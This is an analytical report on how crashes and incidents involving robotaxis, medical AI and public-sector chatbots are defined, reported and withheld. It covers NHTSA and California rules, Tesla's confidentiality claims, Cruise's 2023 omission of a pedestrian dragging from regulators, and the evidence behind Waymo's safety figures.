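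The notice rule therefore penalises companies for monitoring their cars more closely, because a carmaker that installs automatic crash alerts will have more crashes to report than an equally safe rival that waits for complaints. The safety board wants NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to send such alerts. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes requiring manufacturers that are technically able to monitor their cars to find and report crashes. It also objects that companies can redact their descriptions of crashes.

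NHTSA kept the definition in 2026. It pointed out that notice can come from any source, not only a car's own data, and that acting on allegations brings in reports while the evidence is fresh. Neither point answers the objection that a company can choose not to collect the information.

This problem should be much smaller for driverless taxis. Their operators usually own or closely monitor the vehicles, which have many cameras and sensors, so a serious crash would be hard to miss. The sensors could still fail to register a light bump.

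### California's disengagement reports

Crashes are rare in supervised testing, partly because the test driver prevents them. California therefore required companies to report disengagements, the times when a person or the system ended automated driving, if the technology had failed or the driver had needed to take over for safety.

The company decided whether safety had required the disengagement. Suppose a test driver takes the wheel as the car approaches a group of children. The car might have slowed by itself a moment later, and engineers who want a good record have a reason to conclude that it would have. A company that told its drivers to intervene early could also report more disengagements than one that let them wait, even if its software was better. Testing on quiet roads would reduce the number.

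The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old rule differently, saying in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the DMV's description and the text of its regulation differed on what to count, companies may well have differed too. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV argues that the rule led to too many reports of routine events unrelated to safety.

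California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Companies now report cases in which a test driver took over because of a system failure, instead of reporting disengagements. The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

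The new definition should remove a lot of noise, but it relies on a judgment by the company that may be harder for outsiders to check. Suppose the software misreads a junction and a test driver stops the car from running a red light. The company could argue that nothing malfunctioned because every component worked as designed, even though the design was wrong and a safety regulator would want to know about the event.

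Other parts of the rules leave less to interpretation. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A sensor can detect hard braking without anyone deciding who was at fault. The mileage also provides the exposure figure that the federal order lacks.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, so someone other than the manufacturer creates the record. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

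### Harm without a crash

None of the four standards in the invented log would count a taxi that blocked an ambulance, even if the patient died, because there would be no impact between a vehicle and another road user or property. They also wouldn't count a taxi that drove past a stopped school bus unless it hit someone.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In July 2026 the federal government urged developers to stop their vehicles interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, because vehicles that can't interact safely with emergency crews endanger the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

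In November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard" there, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones.

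A low crash rate is compatible with these concerns. Waymo's cars could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still handle school buses badly. Most cars that pass a stopped school bus hit nobody, so a fleet could do it many times before the danger appeared in its crash figures. Counting the violations would give an earlier warning.

Regulators are starting to set thresholds for such events. From 2028, a California law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) gives the same threshold. A company that always cleared its cars in 25 minutes would avoid the penalty, though a delay of that length at a fire could do serious harm.

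NHTSA also plans to define and test the driving skills that an automated vehicle must show. The proposed rulemaking would identify measures for tracking safety outcomes, according to OMB's entry. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. For now, the agency can investigate events that aren't crashes, but it depends on complaints, news reports and other sources to find out about them.

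### Medical devices

US rules on medical devices require reports of some events that harm nobody. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days after the company becomes aware of the event, so these rules have the notice problem too.

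Hospitals have a narrower duty. They must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. Doctors' own practices are exempt. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so none of these duties applies to it.

Suppose an AI system misses a bleed on a brain scan and a radiologist spots it. The patient gets the right treatment and is not injured, so the hospital does not have to report the miss. The radiologist may not even note that the software was wrong, and the manufacturer may never find out.

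Even a manufacturer that does find out may have nothing to report. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If the developer specified that the software would detect 90% of bleeds, it can be expected to miss about one in ten, so a single miss doesn't show a malfunction. An evaluator would need many scans, including those where the software raised no alarm, to learn whether the actual detection rate had fallen to 80%.

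Studies of the FDA's database of device reports have found few errors that were caught before they caused harm. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Harm occurred in 16%, and another 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. Only 4% were near misses in which someone had stepped in to prevent harm. Clinicians probably catch far more errors than this, because nobody has to report the ones they catch.

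Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, were the main contributor in 82% of the reports. User mistakes accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. A trial that tests only the algorithm would miss both problems.

Many FDA medical device reports are too vague to show whether AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, and that 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. The FDA's database can't be used to calculate a failure rate for medical AI because its count of failures is incomplete and it doesn't record how many patients each device was used on.

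A clinical trial can do better by recording what the AI advised, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient, whether or not anything went wrong. The Kenyan studies of AI Consult kept much of this information.

### The EU definition and government chatbots

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a serious incident for AI in general. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

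- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers more than crashes. It includes indirect harm, so an ambulance delay that killed a patient could qualify. Unlawful discrimination could also qualify, even if it injured nobody. But a near miss doesn't, however dangerous it was.

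Providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in areas such as policing, hiring and access to public benefits, must report incidents. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the developer often makes the first judgment about whether its own system caused the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for the most disruptive incidents. For AI medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since the EU's device rules already cover physical harm.

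The Act originally set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments negotiated in 2026, postpones the rules for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The reporting article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it has little practical effect until they apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

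A government chatbot that answers general questions about tax or passports would usually fall outside the high-risk category, but one that helped decide who receives a benefit could be included. Even then, a wrong answer would count only if it led to one of the listed harms.

No rule in the EU, Britain or the United States appears to define an incident specifically for an ordinary government chatbot. Data protection law in Britain and the EU would require a department to report a personal data breach, such as its chatbot revealing someone's tax records, but not a chatbot giving thousands of people the wrong deadline. The department can decide whether a wrong answer is an incident, a complaint or an error to fix in the next version. Someone who loses a benefit because of that answer may never learn that the chatbot was wrong, and the department may have no record of the loss.

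## What may an operator keep back, and what happens when it misreports?

A company that reports a crash to NHTSA can keep some of the report from the public. The crash reporting order lets it claim three items as confidential business information: the driving software version, whether the vehicle was within its permitted conditions, and the company's written narrative of the crash. No national rule requires a company to publish how many miles its vehicles drive.

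The narrative is often the most important part of a crash report. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit a fixed object at 8 mph and someone was slightly hurt. Tesla withheld the explanation until May 2026. The software had got stuck, and a remote operator had taken over and driven the car up a kerb into a metal fence.

### Waymo's miles and Tesla's narratives

Waymo gives up some control by voluntarily disclosing its mileage, because anyone can combine the miles with the federal crash reports to calculate a crash rate that may be unfavorable to the company. But Waymo can stop disclosing the mileage at any time, and outsiders have no count of their own to check it against.

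According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only company running automated driving systems that redacted the narrative in every crash report. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the rest published detailed accounts. Tesla later refiled all 17 of its reports with the narratives unredacted.

In six of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into a stationary Tesla. In another six, the Tesla hit something stationary while its software was driving: a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a tow truck and, twice, a kerb. Remote operators caused two more when they took over stuck cars and drove one into a fence and the other into a construction barricade. The other three involved a dog, a car reversing the wrong way, and an SUV that hit a Tesla from behind as the Tesla crept forward at a junction. All 17 cars had a safety monitor on board, so we can learn little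 from these crashes about how the software would perform without one.

Tesla had therefore been hiding evidence in its favour as well as evidence against it, which shows that a company's secrecy is a poor guide to how bad its record is. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, acknowledged that other drivers had caused many of the crashes.

The remote-operator crashes were the more important discovery, because a count of software failures would not include them. Electrek (2026) later reported a third such crash, in Houston. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether three crashes is a lot.

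Tesla seems to have kept its robotaxi crash narratives public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car with two riders drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. Tesla has been less open in its driver assistance reports. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

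### One sentence about the Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a robotaxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

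The agency sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got about four. Its public answer to all 21 requests was "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

NHTSA can still investigate because it has the full answers, but the secrecy prevents passengers, other road users and independent engineers from judging whether Tesla's reasoning is sound. The agency is rewriting several of the standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

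Tesla has done this before, claiming confidentiality for an entire submission about its Autopilot driver assistance system in 2021, InsideEVs reported, and for all its answers about the safety of its Austin robotaxis in 2025. In the robotaxi case, NHTSA said that federal law restricts its ability to release what companies label as confidential, according to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025). The agency can reject a claim after reviewing it, but until then the label is enough to keep a document out of the public file. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), for example, explains that no public version of a Tesla response exists because Tesla's request covers the entire response.

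This gives companies a reason to claim too much. A broad claim takes little effort to make, and agency staff then have to review it.

### The companies' case

In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep data on eight reported crashes confidential. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) argues that releasing the data would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing what the software can do, which data points the cars record and how the company investigates incidents.

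Some of that is persuasive. A rival could learn a good deal from detailed sensor logs, and a company that expected its internal analyses to be published might write them less candidly. But a crash on a public road is rarely a trade secret. The other driver, the passengers, bystanders and the police may all know what happened, and a company can describe it without explaining how its software makes decisions. Tesla's competitors have published such descriptions for years, and Tesla now publishes them for its robotaxis.

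Privacy is another reason to withhold information. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into late crash reports from Tesla. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent that October, refers to numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla asked the agency to keep its submission to the investigation confidential "in perpetuity", partly because it contained vehicle identification numbers that could be traced to individuals. That is a good reason to black out the numbers, but Tesla used it to argue for withholding the whole submission.

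Companies can also argue, with some justification, that crash data invite misleading comparisons. A bare count doesn't adjust for how far each fleet drives or separate a car that someone hit at a red light from one that drove into a pole. But companies make these errors more likely when they withhold the mileage and crash narratives that would correct them.

A company can also publish its own favourable statistics while withholding the records behind them. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's data. Readers can't settle a dispute like that themselves without the records.

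### Medical studies that nobody publishes

Medical researchers can keep back an entire study. In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) searched for the results of 316 AI studies that were listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US government register, and had finished before 2021. Three years after completion, 251 of them (79.4%) had no results on the register or in a journal.

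The figure was originally 82.3%, based on 842 studies, but some of those had finished less than three years before the count. Maru and colleagues' *Correction* (2025) restricted the count to the older studies. The corrected figure is therefore a better measure than the count of 627 registered trials mentioned earlier, which included unfinished ones.

Randomised trials did better, with results from 27 of 74 (36.5%) available within three years. The search probably missed some papers because it relied on authors quoting their registration number. It also left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The problem also occurs outside AI. Maru and colleagues cite a 2003 study of a Spanish hospital, where researchers had published only 31% of approved drug and other clinical trials within three years of finishing them.

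Companies published their results about as often as universities and hospitals did. Across all 842 studies, companies published 13.7% of theirs in a journal within three years, universities 15.1% and hospitals 12.4%. Protecting a product therefore can't be the main reason so few studies were published. People without a product to sell may also lose interest in a disappointing study or fail to get it accepted by a journal.

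A legal duty to post results might increase reporting. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that doing so on the register is compulsory only for certain types of trial. Researchers posted results there within three years for 23.7% of the studies that the FDA regulates, compared with 4.1% of the others. There were only 59 FDA-regulated studies, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, but the gap is large. Most FDA-regulated studies still had no results on the register.

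### Government contracts and transparency records

When a public body buys an AI system, the contract may treat prices, technical documents and test results as the supplier's confidential information, and may give the supplier a say in what the public body publishes. A department that wants to release a high error rate could then face a legal dispute with a company whose software it still needs.

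Members of the public can request such information under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. A department may refuse if the material is a trade secret, or if releasing it would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, including the supplier's or the department's own, but it must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. The official who makes this decision may therefore work for the organisation that the release would embarrass.

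The UK also publishes algorithmic transparency records. In each record, a public body describes what an automated tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what could go wrong. The government introduced the records in 2021 and made them compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. They cover tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people, so a chatbot on a government website should have a record, but an assistant that helps civil servants draft emails may not need one. Departments can leave out sensitive details on much the same grounds as under the Freedom of Information Act.

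A record lets outsiders discover that a tool exists and whom to ask about it, which is often the hardest part. But the operator writes the record, and it describes the tool rather than its mistakes, so a department could publish a complete record for a chatbot without disclosing how many wrong answers it gave during a trial.

### The Cruise crash

A company may keep material from the public, but it may not leave required facts out of its report to the regulator. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left out such facts in October 2023. Much of what is known about the case comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and made public.

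At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

The first impact was unavoidable, according to Cruise, but the dragging was a software failure. The car mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, and after a side impact it would pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

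Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong but didn't show the dragging, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, posted in a 77-member internal chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. Staff discussed the movement at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By then employees also had a 45-second video of the whole incident.

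Cruise's leaders decided not to update what they had told the press. Well into the afternoon, the company's press team was still showing journalists a clip that ended at the impact and telling them that the car had stopped immediately. Several news outlets repeated that claim.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise planned to play officials the full video and answer any questions, which employees described as letting the video speak for itself. Quinn Emanuel's account of the briefings describes how that plan worked in practice.

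| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them | When the dragging came up |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video on 3 October, over a poor connection | Nobody raised it |
| NHTSA | Video that kept cutting out on the morning of 3 October; a full copy that afternoon | NHTSA raised it on 13 October |
| California DMV | Video on 3 October, though the two sides dispute which one; full copy on 13 October | DMV officials raised it on 16 October |
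| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video on the afternoon of 3 October, played several times | Officials asked at once, and Cruise confirmed it |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call on 3 October; written answers and full video on 19 October | The written answers mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case somebody asked about it. Wood played the video from home over a failing internet connection. At least once, he paused it at the impact to take questions and did not restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards, the team marked the question about it as "not discussed".

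The DMV meeting followed within the hour. Most of the Cruise employees present remember the full video playing, perhaps with interruptions. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A search of Wood's computer didn't establish which account was right. Cruise held that California's collision form, which asks for a narrative, applied only to vehicles on testing permits, and this car was on a deployment permit. The DMV therefore had no written account from that form to compare with the briefing.

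Cruise's written report to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. The rules at the time required Cruise to report within a day, and the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report. The deputy general counsel who had called the movement the biggest issue was one of those assigned to approve the report. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

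The paralegal filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review, repeating the same narrative and stating that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news and taken a reply about the woman's medical condition to mean that nothing had changed. Cruise finally described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

Some Cruise employees argued that the form required them only to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. Quinn Emanuel rejected this argument because the instructions mention post-crash details.

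### How the omission came out

Cruise was exposed by video it had already shown city officials on the afternoon after the crash, in which the car moved with the woman underneath. The next day Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged her at least 20 feet. Cruise chose not to respond, and Forbes published the story on 6 October.

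The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, and on 10 October it asked for a longer video. Cruise first showed officials a new version that left out the clearest camera angles of the movement. They insisted on the original, which Cruise uploaded on 13 October. NHTSA had found the dragging in its own copy of the video and opened a safety investigation on 16 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the car's behaviour was unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

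### The law firm's report

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. Cruise and GM were both clients, so the companies paying for the investigation had a strong interest in its findings. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and collected more than 205,000 documents. Their report seems candid despite its clients' interest. It blames poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and it quotes embarrassing internal messages at length.

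Quinn Emanuel, however, examined only how Cruise had dealt with regulators, other officials and the media, not whether its cars or safety processes were adequate. A separate engineering firm, Exponent, studied the technical causes, and Cruise redacted parts of that study as confidential business information. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview any regulators, so on the disputed DMV meeting it had the DMV's written order but heard in person only from Cruise's side.

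The firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's employees had tried to mislead regulators. It reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA and played it to city officials on the same day. But one interviewee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask", and another remembered talk of having dodged a bullet. The firm held that relief after the meeting did not prove that employees had planned to mislead the DMV.

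That reasoning is a good argument against a company-wide plan to suppress the video, but a weaker one against the possibility that some employees hoped officials wouldn't notice the dragging and relied on the video as proof that they had disclosed it. The messages about being lucky fit that possibility, but they also fit simple relief.

Ten months later, Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The company admitted the charge and accepted responsibility, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

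The admission and the law firm's finding conflict less than they seem to, though they are hard to reconcile completely. The charge was about the written crash report, while much of the firm's reasoning about intent was about the briefings and the video. The firm's wording, "does not establish", also leaves open what later evidence might show, and the firm said its review was continuing. The admission isn't a neutral finding either, because Cruise made it to avoid a trial, and so no court tested whether any particular employee had meant to deceive NHTSA.

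The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including the failed video and the sentence missing from the report. Prosecutors called the internal investigation thorough and credited Cruise for publishing it. The commissioned report therefore seems a good source for who knew what and when, but it is weaker on motive, where its client had the most to lose and the evidence was most open to interpretation.

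### Could the penalties deter anyone?

Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. The order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by postcode, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. The settlement thus gave NHTSA mileage figures that it doesn't routinely require from anyone.

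In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. For three years it had to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Prosecutors held back the charge but could revive the case if Cruise broke these terms. SFist (2024) reported that the California Public Utilities Commission had separately fined the company $112,500.

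The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was worth at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024).

Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a company that fears for its permit. Suppose honest disclosure would bring a suspension costing $50 million, and the company thinks it has an even chance of hiding the facts. If regulators catch it, it pays for the suspension plus a $2 million fine, so concealment has an expected cost of $26 million. The fine would have to reach $50 million for concealment to cost as much as disclosure.

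Regulators can change that calculation by treating honest companies more leniently. If full disclosure would have brought only a short suspension, costing perhaps $10 million, hiding the facts would not have been worth the risk, even with a small fine. The DMV cited Cruise's omission as one of its two grounds for suspension, so other companies have reason to think that candour might earn them some leniency. Cruise might still have lost its permits if it had disclosed everything on 3 October, because the DMV also objected to how the car had behaved.

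The other consequences were much more severe than the fines. Cruise's chief executive and another co-founder resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. An executive deciding what to tell a regulator would probably fear these consequences more than a fine. But much of the damage came from the crash and the suspension, and no one can say how much the omission added.

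Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. This crash badly injured a woman, several agencies had a video of it, and a reporter was asking questions. Most crashes attract far less attention. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA as part of the settlement, it added necessary details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Omissions from reports like these are much less likely to be noticed.

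## How far can Waymo's safety figures be trusted?

Waymo publishes more safety data than any other robotaxi company, and its own staff have done most of the analysis. On city streets, its cars crash so much less often than human drivers that plausible errors in the company's data could not explain the whole difference. The exact size of the difference is less certain, and there is little evidence yet about deaths, freeways or other companies' cars.

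### The company's own studies

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. All seven authors worked for Waymo. They found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo (2023) had announced reductions of 85% and 57%. Both figures fell slightly before the peer-reviewed version appeared.

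Both results came from very few crashes, four with injuries and 15 with police reports. The true reduction in injury crashes could plausibly have been from 44% to 96%, and Kusano and colleagues warned about the small numbers.

Whether Waymo's cars did better than human drivers on minor crashes depended on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 16.5 crashes of any severity per million miles. One estimate for human drivers was lower, at 10.5, though chance could explain the difference. Another estimate, from ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors, was much higher, at 64.9. The researchers called the results for minor crashes inconclusive.

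Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher, concluded in 2024 that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano and colleagues replied that she had compared every contact Waymo reported, including some with a test driver on board, with only the human crashes that police recorded. They were right that these counts aren't comparable, which removes the evidence that Waymo is worse at avoiding minor crashes but doesn't show that it is better.

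Six of the seven researchers then extended the work to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. None of the 11 crash types they studied was significantly more common than among human drivers, and injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians and cyclists* (2025) reports 48 injury crashes, 18 in which an airbag inflated, and two with serious injuries.

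By June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last figure works out to about three crashes instead of about 58. Even with so few crashes, the true reduction is unlikely to be smaller than about 85%.

The serious-injury figure depends heavily on how Waymo labels its own crashes. Waymo requests a police report only if its federal crash report described the injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police graded the injury that way too. For human drivers, only the police grade matters, so an injury that the police graded as serious would count even if Waymo's crash report would have called it moderate. The same crash would be left out of Waymo's figure.

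Waymo also lists a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't get the police report before publication. The percentages Waymo published for the end of 2025 also imply about three serious crashes, so it seems to have recorded no more in roughly 100 million further miles. That could be due to good driving, luck or delayed police reports. But even if Waymo had missed six serious crashes, for a total of nine, the reduction would still be about 84%.

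### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo starts with crashes that the police recorded in the counties where it operates. It keeps those that involved passenger vehicles on surface streets and divides their number by the miles such vehicles drove there.

Waymo then allows for injury crashes that people never report. A federal study combined police records, insurance data and a national phone survey, and estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That would make the true rate about 1.47 times the recorded rate (1/0.68). Some correction is fair because Waymo must report any alleged injury. But the estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities and that the margin of error is hard to calculate. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

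The last adjustment is for location. Robotaxis spend more time in dense districts, where crashes are more common, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its own cars drive most. This adjustment raised the human benchmarks by 18% to 29% when Waymo introduced it in October 2024, according to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025).

Both adjustments make Waymo look better, and both are reasonable. Without them, the latest human benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 per million miles to about 2.0, assuming the location adjustment is still about as large as it was in 2024. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 66% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

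Because Waymo controls the comparison, it can also change how crashes are counted. In the same October 2024 release, it began to include injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. It thanked two outsiders whose questions had led to some of the changes in that release.

Waymo has since dropped two less favourable comparisons. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its web page, though not from the downloadable files, because California's records omit many crashes without injuries. That September it said it would stop comparing crashes of every severity, because the 2025 change to the federal order had left no matching human benchmark. Both reasons are good, but the web page now shows only the more severe outcomes, where Waymo's advantage has been clearest.

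### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a useful second source because the other party in the crash, rather than Waymo, files the claim. They also reflect responsibility, since a driver's liability insurer normally pays only when that driver was at fault, whereas a crash count includes every time someone else hits a stationary robotaxi.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, has compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. Its first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), covered 25.3 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included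 only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

However, the second study was a joint project between Waymo and Swiss Re, so it can't count as an outside check on Waymo. Waymo published it, and four of its six authors are also listed as Waymo employees on the company's 7.1-million-mile paper. Swiss Re still has some reason to want accurate figures, since an insurer that underestimates claims loses money.

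### The insurers' institute's count

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It had been submitted to a journal but not yet published there.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. Cruise and its owner General Motors, for example, both had to report the same crash. Merging these records left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or weren't really crashes. They also removed two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

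Next the three researchers read the company's narrative of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of the exposed sensors, which a light bump can break. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted all 159. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes and were operating driverless in 64 of them.

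Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in that period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% to allow for chance.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
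|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result, which IIHS rounded to 4% in its press release, comes from two crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 1.9. One crash fewer would have put Waymo at about half the human rate, and one more would have put it at about 1.6 times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

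The human crash rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco. The police-reported rate that Kusano and colleagues used for San Francisco County alone was 5.86 per million miles. With that benchmark, Waymo's rate would have been 73% below the human rate instead of 35% below. The choice of boundary therefore affects the comparison more than any likely error in counting Waymo's crashes.

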